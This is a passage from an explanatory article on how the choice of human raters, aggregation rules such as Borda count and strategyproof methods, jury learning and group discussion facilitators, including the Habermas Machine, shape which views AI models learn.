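Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. In the American sample, panels of men chose models that the whole population liked less than those chosen by representative panels. Panels of White people chose slightly better than representative panels for the population on average, but worse for people who were not White. An organiser who checked only the average would have preferred the all-White panel. No panel could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model won only 45% of the opening rounds in which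 it appeared, usually against three other models.

This simulation chose among finished models from 2023 and did not train any. A panel that ranks finished models is partly judging their style and refusals, which training on the panel's own ratings could change. The simulation complements the work of Ali and colleagues, who trained models but covered far fewer kinds of people and subjects.

### When background is a poor guide

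A newer study found hardly any demographic differences. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked 550 people to choose between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas that tested empathy, emotional control, assertiveness and impulsiveness. In one, someone has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Ten people judged each of the 2,262 dilemmas.

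Americans, people from England and people from other countries each chose the more empathetic action 42% of the time. Men did so 43% of the time and women 41%. Across all four traits, the widest gap between sizeable groups was six points, with participants under 35 choosing the empathetic action more often than older ones. The raters frequently disagreed about particular dilemmas, but their nationality, age and gender explained little of their overall leanings.

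These averages could hide differences on individual questions. If men favoured empathy in disputes at work and women favoured it in disputes at home, both groups could still average 42%. Taubenfeld and colleagues report no results by ethnicity, religion or politics, and most of their raters came from the United States and the United Kingdom. Their finding is compatible with that of Ali and colleagues, because gender may matter when people judge insults about women but hardly matter when they advise someone about a holiday.

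An analysis of four large datasets on offensive and hateful language helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) point out that a group difference can come from a few unusual raters, or from items that one group happened to see more often. Their statistical model gives every rater and every text its own baseline before estimating the effects of background. In two of the datasets, including one in which an earlier study had found demographic effects, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself.

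Combinations of characteristics mattered more than single ones. In one dataset, older conservatives gave lower hate-speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Comparing raters by age alone would have missed both effects. In another dataset, women seemed to rate texts with slurs about prostitution as more toxic than men did. Raters who cared strongly about protecting vulnerable people also rated differently from other raters, whatever their demographic group.

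Maurer and colleagues also split the raters of one dataset into two random halves with similar backgrounds. Only about half the effects found in one half appeared in the other, so a second panel with the same demographic profile could produce noticeably different ratings. But their method deliberately shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so an effect that seems to be missing may just be small. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which trained language models to predict how individual people would perceive a text, found no relevant association between raters' backgrounds and their ratings.

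In one of Maurer's datasets, the strongest predictors of whether a rater would call a comment toxic were whether they were happy to see it and whether they thought it should be removed. This is unsurprising, because these questions are nearly the same as whether the comment is toxic. An organiser also can't use them to recruit raters, since that would mean asking people about every item in advance.

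Raters' demographics therefore deserve the most weight when the material directly concerns a particular group. Maurer and colleagues suggest that many women from different backgrounds should judge texts with slurs aimed at women. Demographics also matter if raters are to have authority in Coyne's sense, because people affected by the model then have a claim to take part even if their ratings match everyone else's.

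For most other purposes, age and gender are poor proxies for people's values. A panel can have the right number of women and pensioners and still consist mainly of graduates who spend a lot of time online. Unlike filling quotas from a website's existing users, drawing people at random from the whole population would also bring in differences that nobody thought to measure, provided most of those invited took part.

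In the screening example, if men and women were equally likely to agree with the organisers, the test would raise the share of raters who agreed from 50% to 86% without changing the gender balance. A company could therefore select raters by opinion and still truthfully publish balanced demographic figures.

Better predictions of how people will rate would make it easier to select raters by their likely views. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) compares ways to describe a rater to a model that predicts ratings: demographics, a few earlier ratings, or a profile of values inferred from those ratings. Organisers could use such profiles to find viewpoints that their panel lacks. They could also drop people who are likely to disagree, without having to test them.

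### From crowdworkers to specialists

While researchers worked on making panels more representative, AI companies increasingly wanted experts. Infobae's *La revolución laboral de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a move from poorly paid workers in developing countries to highly qualified professionals. In January 2026, the training-data firm Mercor was paying about 30,000 such professionals a total of about $2 million a day. They earned over $95 an hour on average, and radiologists could earn up to $375. By August the daily total was above $4 million, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). xAI also turned to specialists after its layoffs in 2025.

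No program can check the quality of a financial analysis or an advertisement. Chatbots trained on general ratings had become good at sounding clever but were not reliable enough for such work. AI companies therefore began paying professionals to write detailed descriptions of what good work in their field contains.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of Dzieza's feature, follows one of these workers through recruitment and screening. Katya, a former journalist who had moved into marketing, clicked on a LinkedIn advertisement for writing work from $45 an hour. It led to a Mercor page that asked her to turn on her camera for an interview with an AI called Melvin. The page looked so suspicious that she closed it. Some weeks later, still out of work, she received a message inviting her to apply to Mercor and did the interview, in which Melvin asked specific questions about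 her CV. Mercor then required a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

She joined several hundred people who were writing questions that a user might ask, ideal answers, and long lists of criteria for judging an answer. Her managers didn't tell her whose model the work was for. The project stopped after two days. Her next job was to rate real conversations with a chatbot, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. The things she had to judge included whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate. The offer came 45 minutes before an introductory meeting on a Sunday evening.

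This kind of recruitment favours people with credentials who can accept irregular work at short notice. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Busy doctors or lawyers are less likely to take part, and people without professional qualifications have little chance of getting the specialist work. The people who will use the chatbot may also have no say, even though learners in Vietnam, for example, may have their own view of which tone is polite.

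Replacing lay raters with experts mostly improves answers to factual questions, because a pharmacist is better than a random member of the public at spotting a wrong dose. But many professional tasks also involve choices that expertise doesn't settle. A psychologist writing criteria for how to answer a user panicking about a presentation might reward a proven breathing exercise, while someone who has felt that panic might care more about not feeling like a patient. Lawyers and their clients may disagree about how much risk to take in a letter.

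The survey that accompanied PRISM suggests that leaving out the public matters most on questions of values. Participants broadly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. The importance of a model fitting their own values averaged 54, and the ratings varied widely. None of the experiments described here compared specialists with ordinary crowdworkers, so it is unknown how much choosing one over the other changes a trained model. A specialist may have more influence, though, because an AI model can apply one person's written criteria to thousands of answers, while a crowdworker's vote between two replies counts only once.

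## When raters disagree, whose view does the model learn?

Raters will disagree on some questions however carefully an organiser recruits them, and training has to turn their conflicting choices into a single score for each reply. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that this step amounts to choosing a voting rule, although the usual account of reward learning presents it as a technical detail.

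Suppose raters compare replies A and B. For 60% of them, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. The other 40% care much more: B is worth 10 to them and A is worth 0. If everyone picks the reply they like better, A wins 60% of the comparisons, but B has the higher average benefit:

average benefit of A = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

average benefit of B = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

The preference data record only the 60%, which training can amplify to about 98% of the model's answers.

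*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about other topics than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly harms the students who needed it to afford college.

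Coyne notes that people can more easily accept losing a majority vote if they have other chances to win. Low-income applicants might not have those chances, since the same customers would also outvote them on questions about loans and application fees.

### Comparing how much people care

The values 1 and 10 assume that everyone's benefit fits on one scale, which nobody can observe directly. A person who reports a 10 may feel strongly or may just tend to give high scores. If each person's favourite counts as 1 and the other option as 0, A averages 0.6 and B 0.4, so the majority's choice also has the higher average. Outside evidence can sometimes help, such as the cost in dollars of missing a grant, but there is no similar measure of how much someone dislikes a chatbot's tone.

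Comparisons contain some information about strength of feeling, because people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose 60% of raters value A 1 point more than B, and the other 40% value B 10 points more than A. Under the logistic function that reward models use, the first group picks A 73% of the time and the second picks B almost every time. A gets 44% of the votes, so training favours B. But if every value doubles, the first group picks A 88% of the time, and A wins with 53%. The result therefore depends on how decisive people are as well as on who cares more.

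Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, if relevant differences between raters are hidden. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much this can cost. They assume that everyone's benefit lies between 0 and 1 and that raters waver according to the logistic function, with a multiplier c for how decisive they are. If each person gives one comparison, the share of the best achievable average benefit that any method can guarantee is at most:

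(2/c) × (1 − exp(−c)) / (1 + exp(−c))

With c = 5, a rater picks a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99% of the time, and the guarantee is at most 39%. Nash learning, which looks for a model whose answers no other model's answers would beat in an average vote, reaches this limit. When raters are very decisive, RLHF guarantees at most about half as much, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model can make its worst case far worse. These bounds are for the least favourable population possible, so a real chatbot may do much better.

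### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as the rater's income or how the rater interprets the word "helpful". They prove that when such differences are hidden, standard preference learning ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average share of the vote against the other replies.

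The reason lies in how training fits the scores. The penalty is smallest when, for every reply a:

sum of a's predicted vote shares against the others = sum of a's actual vote shares against the others

A reply with a higher reward always has a higher predicted total, so the order of the rewards must match the order of the actual totals.

With two replies, the Borda winner is the majority's choice. A third reply can change the result. Suppose raters see three replies to the user panicking about a presentation. A suggests a practice run, B bluntly tells the user to stop overthinking, and C blandly wishes them luck. Sixty percent of the raters rank them A, C, B. The other 40% find A patronising and rank them C, B, A.

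| Reply | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (practice run) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (blunt) | 40% | – | 0% | 20% |
| C (bland) | 40% | 100% | – | 70% |

C wins, although 60% of raters prefer A to both of the others. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a weight of β = 0.1, and that model favours none of the three, full optimisation would make C about 21 times as likely as A. Without the penalty, training would produce only C, because RLHF then always picks the Borda winner, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains.

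If the organiser had never shown B, A would have beaten C by 60 to 40 and become 58 times as likely. B was nobody's favourite, yet including it reversed the outcome. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that adding replies similar to existing ones can also change the winner. An organiser could therefore change the result by accident when choosing which outputs to compare.

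The effect on minorities is mixed. The 40% got their favourite here because nobody ranked it last. A minority whose favourite most people dislike will usually lose, however strongly its members feel, because each rater adds to a reply's count only the share of other replies they rank below it. An applicant who cannot afford college without the Pell Grant counts no more than one who finds the subject slightly dull. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that ignoring strength of feeling can also be a safeguard, since a model that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* repeats a classic criticism that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

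The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all the replies, and a reward model that can give each reply any score. Real training only approximates these conditions. The outcome may also depend on how organisers collect labels. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that when only one evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF does choose a reply that beats every rival by majority, if there is one. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that different training penalties correspond to different voting rules, so an engineer who changes the penalty for technical reasons may also change whose view prevails.

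### Keeping the disagreement in the data

Ali and colleagues kept every rating. An alternative that goes further is to stop reducing the votes to a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores. The model trains on the same comparisons, and the range should widen where hidden differences lead raters to opposite preferences.

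The researchers tested their method on Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, without labeling which of the two each comparison was about. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, a standard reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time. One version of the new method did so 32% of the time using its average score, but only 13% using a pessimistic score from the bottom 1% of the range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

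The hidden difference in this test was between two sets of instructions, so the test is only indirect evidence about people with different values. The organiser also has to decide how pessimistic the score should be. Scoring every reply near the bottom of its range gives whoever objects most something like a veto.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) use several reward models instead of one. They train the first on the raters' vote shares, train each later one on the errors that remain, and adjust each model's weight. They aim for reward models with 70% of the total weight to score response A higher when 70% of raters prefer it. An organiser could then train a separate language model on each reward model and pick among the language models at random, in proportion to the weights. Users would then get A about seven times in ten,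 instead of almost every time.

On four public datasets, two to four such reward models matched the vote shares better than any single model that had to name one winner for each pair. The gains levelled off at about six models. This baseline is easy to beat because a model that can only answer 0% or 100% can never match a 70–30 split, which an ordinary reward model can predict. In one of the datasets, the votes came from AI models' scores rather than from people.

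The method works without recording who gave which rating. This protects privacy but makes it impossible to identify the groups behind the votes, because many different populations could produce the same vote shares. Halpern and colleagues let the organiser decide whether users see several answers, choose a model, get one at random, or receive a merged compromise. They also show how to remove reward models that disagree too often with the population, which could exclude a dangerous view or a merely unpopular one.

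A model can also predict raters' overall choices correctly while making serious errors about particular groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example in which two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, but a model predicts 20% and 80%. Its overall figure of 50% is correct, even though its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. To find such errors, an organiser would need to record which group each rater belongs to and collect enough ratings from each group.

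### Choosing a jury

Jury learning makes explicit the choice of whose views count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Jury Learning* for software that detects toxic comments. They train a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would rate a new comment. Whoever runs the software describes a jury, for example six women and six men with equal numbers of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian members. The system picks raters who fit the description, predicts their ratings, and combines them into a verdict. It repeats the draw 100 times and uses the median verdict, so that one unusual jury cannot determine the result.

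Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose a 12-seat jury by gender, race and politics, and could analyse 16 of the juries. White people had given 74% of the ratings in the original dataset. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. On average, these juries changed 13.6% of a standard classifier's verdicts. The changes were mostly on divisive comments, where two raters disagreed 46% of the time, compared with 37% for other comments.

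The method also predicted the chosen jurors' ratings better than the standard classifier did, cutting the average error from 1.05 to 0.62 points. This error measures how faithfully the software represents the chosen jurors, not whether the moderators chose the right ones. Gordon and colleagues leave that choice to the organisation using the software. They warn that someone could leave out a relevant group or put racists on a jury, and they want organisations to publish the composition of their juries so that people can challenge it. The jurors have no power in the usual sense, because they never see the comment and cannot question the prediction made in their name.

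*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) applied a similar idea to a language model's replies. The model writes several candidates, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman tested this with simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, giving each century its own mixture of weights on moral values such as care, loyalty and purity. Each jury had 30 members, and the table shows the most common winner across 200 random juries.

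| Question | 16th-century jury | 20th-century jury | Mixed jury, plurality or instant runoff | Mixed jury, Borda or Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | Reply 6 | Reply 8 | Reply 6 | Reply 8 |
| Marriage | Reply 4 | Reply 6 | Reply 4 | Reply 6 |
| Witchcraft | Reply 3 | Reply 3 | Reply 3 | Reply 3 |

Plurality picks the reply that the most jurors rank first, and instant runoff repeatedly removes the reply that the fewest rank first. Copeland's rule picks the reply that beats the most others in head-to-head majority votes. On gender equality and marriage, with a jury drawn equally from all three centuries, plurality and instant runoff chose the reply the 16th-century jurors favoured, probably because those jurors mostly agreed with one another while the later ones were divided.

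Freedman invented the jurors and their values, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this would happen with real people. It does show that someone who had already published a balanced jury could still change the outcome by choosing a different voting rule. Freedman regards the jury, the candidates and the rule as settings that operators can adjust openly, but this is an improvement only if outsiders can see them.

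### Putting the worst-off group first

Another approach is to train the model for whichever group it currently serves worst. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, built this into direct preference optimisation and a related method. Their versions minimise the error for the group where it is largest, whereas ordinary training minimises the average error over all comparisons.

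Suppose a majority group supplies 80% of the ratings and a minority supplies 20%. One version of a model has an error of 0.3 for the majority and 0.9 for the minority, while another has 0.5 and 0.6. Ordinary training minimizes the average error, so it selects the first version, which averages 0.42 compared with 0.52 for the second. Group-robust training minimizes the largest group error, so it selects the second version, whose largest error is 0.6 instead of 0.9.

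The algorithm gets there by reweighting the groups as it goes:

1. It draws a comparison from one group and measures the model's error on it.
2. It raises that group's weight by an amount that depends on the error, correcting for how much data the group has.
3. It rescales the weights of all the groups so that they add up to one.
4. It adjusts the model, taking a larger step if the group's weight is high, and draws again.

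Ramesh and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred one and a random other answer as the rejected one. Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced error for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries over five training runs.

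The test avoids the hardest kind of conflict because each prompt named the country, so the model could learn a separate answer for each one. A chatbot that does not know where its user lives would have to give everyone the same answer. The researchers also treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, which erased minority views within the country. The method was meant to protect minorities, but it did so only for those the researchers had defined as groups.

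Whoever defines the groups holds much of the power. If low-income applicants are their own group, the college chatbot has to serve them well, but if the company groups its customers by state, their preferences are averaged with those of everyone else in their state. The group with the largest error may also be the one whose members disagree most among themselves, and giving it extra weight can't satisfy people who want opposite things. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the worst-off group can lower average performance. They offer a setting that balances the two, and the organiser has to choose its value.

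### Raters who exaggerate

All these methods assume that people report their preferences honestly, but a Borda count can give them a reason not to. In the example with three replies, A lost to the bland reply C even though 60% of raters liked A best. If some of those raters, making up more than 20% of all raters, had pretended to prefer the blunt reply B to C, C's count would have fallen below 60% and A would have won.

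This trick requires raters to guess how others will vote, which paid workers who see one comparison at a time can hardly do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler one. In its model, the training method estimates how much weight each rater gives to features of a reply, such as its warmth, and then averages the weights. A rater who picks the warmer reply every time seems to care more about warmth than one who picks it 73% of the time. Because the method infers the strength of a preference from its consistency, a rater who only mildly prefers warmth can gain influence by always picking the warmer reply.

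Suppose three raters have weights of +1, +1 and −1 on warmth. The average is +0.33, so the model learns to be warm. If the third rater rates as if their weight were −5, the average becomes −1 and the model learns to be cold.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under one existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case reduce the average benefit from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. In their proof, the rater claims to care about a feature that matters to nobody. A real rater might claim to care about bullet points, for example, if the replies they liked happened to use them. Raters can also manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to help the worst-off rater.

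A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. The paper's main theorem is that any strategyproof method with k raters can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable average benefit. With 40 raters, the number OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, that is 2.5%. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about elections which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. The fixed voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the two options may both be nearly worthless. Neither problem has to occur in practice, but no strategyproof method can rule out both without further assumptions.

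Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore add an assumption and settle for a method that is almost strategyproof. They assume that the model can adjust each feature independently, for instance becoming warmer without becoming longer. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows (an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best explains a rater's choices):

1. It estimates each rater's weights separately.
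2. It works out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. For each feature, it takes the median across raters, for every combination of plausible weights.
4. It judges each possible model by the least favourable of these medians and picks the model that does best.

In the example with three raters, the median weight on warmth is +1 whether the third rater reports −1 or −5, so that rater gains nothing by exaggerating. Raters still have some incentive to lie because the estimates are uncertain. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each rater makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. Part of the bound on lost benefit also grows with the number of raters. An organiser who doubled the number of raters would need four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep that part constant.

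These mathematical guarantees assume that a rater's preferences are a simple weighted sum of known features, and that the median is close to the average when there are many raters. In the example that opened this section, 60% of raters lean towards A by 1 and 40% lean towards B by 10. The median is a lean of 1 towards A, but the average is a lean of 3.4 towards B. The algorithm would choose A, the mild majority's preference, because it limits the effect of exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel.

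The median method also requires a record of which rater made each choice, and it counts every rater equally. An organiser could therefore move the median by hiring more people from one side, without anyone lying.

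## How does a facilitator change what a group says?

Most of the raters described so far worked alone. Organisers also gather views in workshops, panels and group calls, where people talk before they judge. The facilitator, who may be a person or an AI system, can change the result without altering anyone's vote.

Suppose a company invites ten people to discuss how a chatbot should reply to a user who is panicking about a presentation. The facilitator opens with "How could the reply be kinder?", which makes kindness the goal before anyone has proposed it. A confident participant speaks first and longest, so the others mostly respond to that person's idea. When someone suggests breathing exercises, the facilitator nods, and when someone suggests blunt advice, the facilitator moves on. After twenty minutes the facilitator says that everyone seems to agree, so anyone who disagrees has to interrupt.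 Whoever writes the summary then reports that participants wanted warmth, although three of them mainly wanted practical help. If the company turns that sentence into a rating instruction or rubric line, it will affect thousands of judgements.

There is little direct evidence of how often facilitators change what groups say in sessions about AI. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) called the use of such methods for aligning AI "remarkably nascent". The experiments described here dealt with national spending, coursework, income redistribution, public policy and charity, so applying their findings to chatbot feedback is an inference. Facilitators might have more influence over chatbot feedback, because many participants have no settled view on a chatbot's tone and the organiser often pays them. But participants with nothing to gain from pleasing a facilitator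 might feel free to ignore the facilitator's views.

### Experiments with discussion leaders

*The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) examines a national discussion of economic priorities that the UN Development Program organised in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off West Africa. The organisers drew discussion leaders at random from a pool of public officials and civil society leaders, and randomly assigned some to more than one group. If leaders made no difference, two groups with the same leader should have been no more alike than any other two.

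Groups with the same leader were much more alike. Spada and Vreeland (2013) report in *Who Moderates the Moderators?* that differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes. Groups also moved towards their leaders' own preferences. Humphreys and his co-authors recorded these preferences a week after the discussions, so the groups could have influenced the leaders instead. They thought this unlikely, because the leaders would have had to be both very influential and very easily influenced. Some of the variation between leaders could still be chance, since each led only a few groups, and any small set of groups will differ somewhat from the rest. The figure also doesn't show how the leaders influenced their groups.

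Spada and Vreeland tested one possible mechanism in a politics course at Yale in 2007. The 107 students chose their coursework by binding majority vote and didn't know they were in an experiment. After stating their preferences privately, they met in 24 groups of four to six, each with a graduate student as moderator. They discussed the writing requirement for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot, then did the same for the exams.

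Every moderator read out three short scripted statements, at the beginning, middle and end. In some groups the statements were neutral. In others they supported one option, and the moderator also nodded at students who agreed and shook their head at those who didn't. Moderators could do nothing else to influence the group.

With neutral moderators, 17% of students voted for one short paper and a long final paper, and the rest chose three short papers. Moderators who argued for the long paper raised support for it by 20.5 percentage points. Those who argued for the short papers lowered it by 14 points, but this effect was only weakly significant, partly because so few students favored the long paper to begin with. For exams, 94% of students with neutral moderators chose a midterm and a final covering only the later lectures. Moderators who argued for a single cumulative exam reduced that share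 by about 20 points.

The moderators complained that the script left them paralysed and unable to influence anyone. Real moderators have many more options. At meetings of the participatory budgeting council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, one of the two researchers had seen moderators interrupt people, shout, manipulate the agenda and threaten participants.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the moderator's argument from the effect of the moderator's endorsement. The students may have heard a good reason they hadn't thought of, which is what discussion is meant to provide, or they may have deferred to the moderator, a graduate student, in which case the vote partly recorded the moderator's opinion. A company reading the results of a feedback session would have the same difficulty.

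Facilitators do not always have a visible effect. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a nationally representative sample of Tanzanian voters to discuss how to spend the revenue from newly discovered gas. Deliberation increased support for independent oversight and for limits on government borrowing, and the study found no evidence that facilitators or other group members had skewed the result. James Fishkin, one of the co-authors, developed deliberative polling, which relies on neutral moderators. An earlier experiment that Spada and Vreeland cite also found no robust difference between groups with active and passive moderators, none of whom expressed a view. Facilitators seem most likely to have a large effect when they show their own opinions.

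### How many independent opinions a panel provides

Even honest facilitators differ in style, and people who share a facilitator may end up giving similar answers. Their answers then carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose 200 people take part, each of five facilitators has 40 people (m = 40), and the correlation between the answers of two people with the same facilitator is 0.1 (ρ = 0.1). The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is then 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, so the sample provides about as much information as 200 / 4.9 ≈ 41 independent people. For a question that splits the panel evenly, the margin of error grows from about 7 percentage points to 15.

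The table shows what happens when more facilitators share the same 200 people.

| Facilitators | People with each | Design effect | Equivalent independent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 4.9 | 41 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.9 | 69 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.9 | 105 |
| 40 | 5 | 1.4 | 143 |

Recruiting more participants helps much less. With five facilitators, 2,000 participants would be worth about 49 independent ones, and no number of participants could be worth more than 50 (the number of facilitators divided by ρ). A company could truthfully say it had consulted thousands of people even though most of the uncertainty came from the five facilitators.

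The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the right value for AI feedback sessions is unknown. The one-third figure from São Tomé can't replace it, because that figure describes variation in group outcomes and leaves out differences between individuals within a group. The formula also covers only differences between facilitators. If all five share a bias because the same company trained them, their groups will agree with one another and ρ will be small despite the bias.

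The same arithmetic weakens the Yale result a little. Spada and Vreeland treated the students as independent, although each script applied to a whole group whose members then talked to each other. Groups averaged 4.5 students. If the correlation within groups was 0.2, the design effect would be 1.7 and the correct standard errors would be about 30% larger than reported. The main estimate for the long paper would then fall just short of significance at the 5% level, but the estimate that adjusts for students' earlier preferences would still be significant.

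### Who speaks and who seems influential

A discussion can be unequal even when the facilitator stays silent. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) ran 94 five-person groups in which an assistant read the instructions and then sat apart without moderating. Each group had to agree on a rule for redistributing money they would earn later in the session, and the discussions lasted 25 minutes on average. The researchers randomly varied how many women were in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. They measured each person's speaking time from a separate audio track.

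If everyone spoke equally, each person would have 20% of the speaking time. The table shows the average share for a man and for a woman in the mixed groups.

| Women in the group | Man, majority rule | Woman, majority rule | Man, unanimous rule | Woman, unanimous rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
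| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

A lone woman spoke much less than the men under majority rule, but the gap was small and not statistically significant when the group had to be unanimous. Unanimity did not help women in general, since a lone man also spoke more under it, taking nearly 29% of the time compared with 18% under majority rule. Karpowitz and colleagues argue that a group that needs every vote has to listen to its minority, whichever gender that is. Groups with three women do not fit this theory well, because the outnumbered men still spoke far more than the women under majority rule. Each combination had only six to ten groups, so this could be noise.

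When participants privately named the most influential member of their group after the discussion, they tended to name people who had talked more. In the researchers' model, raising someone's share of the talk from 13% to 21.8% is associated with about 67% more votes for that person. That increase equals the gap between a lone woman and the men around her under majority rule. Talking may not have caused all of this, because people with persuasive ideas may also get more chances to speak. *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, a related analysis by Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, found that women who were few in number under majority rule faced a negative balance of interruptions, and then both they and others saw them as less influential. With unanimous rule or more women, the balance was positive.

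These studies measured who spoke and who seemed influential, not whether the groups would have chosen differently if everyone had spoken equally. All the participants were white and non-Hispanic, so the studies don't show how race or ethnicity changes the pattern. They do show that an organiser can affect a conversation before the facilitator says anything, by choosing who sits together and how the group will make its decision.

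Rules about speaking turns can also affect how a group votes. In some of the Yale groups, students could speak for only a minute at a time, and no one could speak twice until everyone had been given a chance to speak. Votes for the unpopular long paper were 17 points higher in these groups, whatever the moderator said. The rules had no significant effect in the discussion of exams, where the minority was tiny.

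### The Habermas Machine

An AI facilitator can read every participant's contribution, and it does not shout or get tired. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Its development was unusually similar to an AI feedback session, because participants judged the statements it wrote and the researchers trained it on those judgements.

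About five people consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion, typically about 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A personalised reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the ones to show.
4. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
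5. Each person privately writes a critique, and the machine uses the critiques to produce revised statements.
6. The participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

The voting rule ignores near-duplicates, so several similar drafts can't split the vote between them. The organiser still chooses the rule. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later assessment of the machine, describes this choice as a transparent way that organisers could give minorities more weight. In an earlier version of the system, the options ranged from counting everyone equally to counting only the person who disagreed most.

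Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, about 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

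This is a modest advantage over trained amateurs, and it does not show that the machine would beat a professional facilitator. The human mediators also had no critique round, an important part of the full procedure. In three other sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68% of the time. To check whether people simply liked whatever came last, the researchers also tested revisions that ignored the critiques, and participants ranked these lower than revisions that used them.

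A group can prefer a statement that doesn't summarise its opinions fairly. A separate set of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer than the human ones and better at capturing the majority view. Their ratings showed no statistically significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The article's summary nevertheless lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages. This may refer to the raters' other judgement that the machine's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

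It also matters whether an organiser records the group's statement or people's private views, because a minority could gain space in the statement while losing supporters in the group. In the experiments, groups became less divided after machine-led deliberation, but not after simply exchanging opinions. Support for the majority position grew. Yet the revised statements gave minority critiques more weight than the minority's size would imply, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

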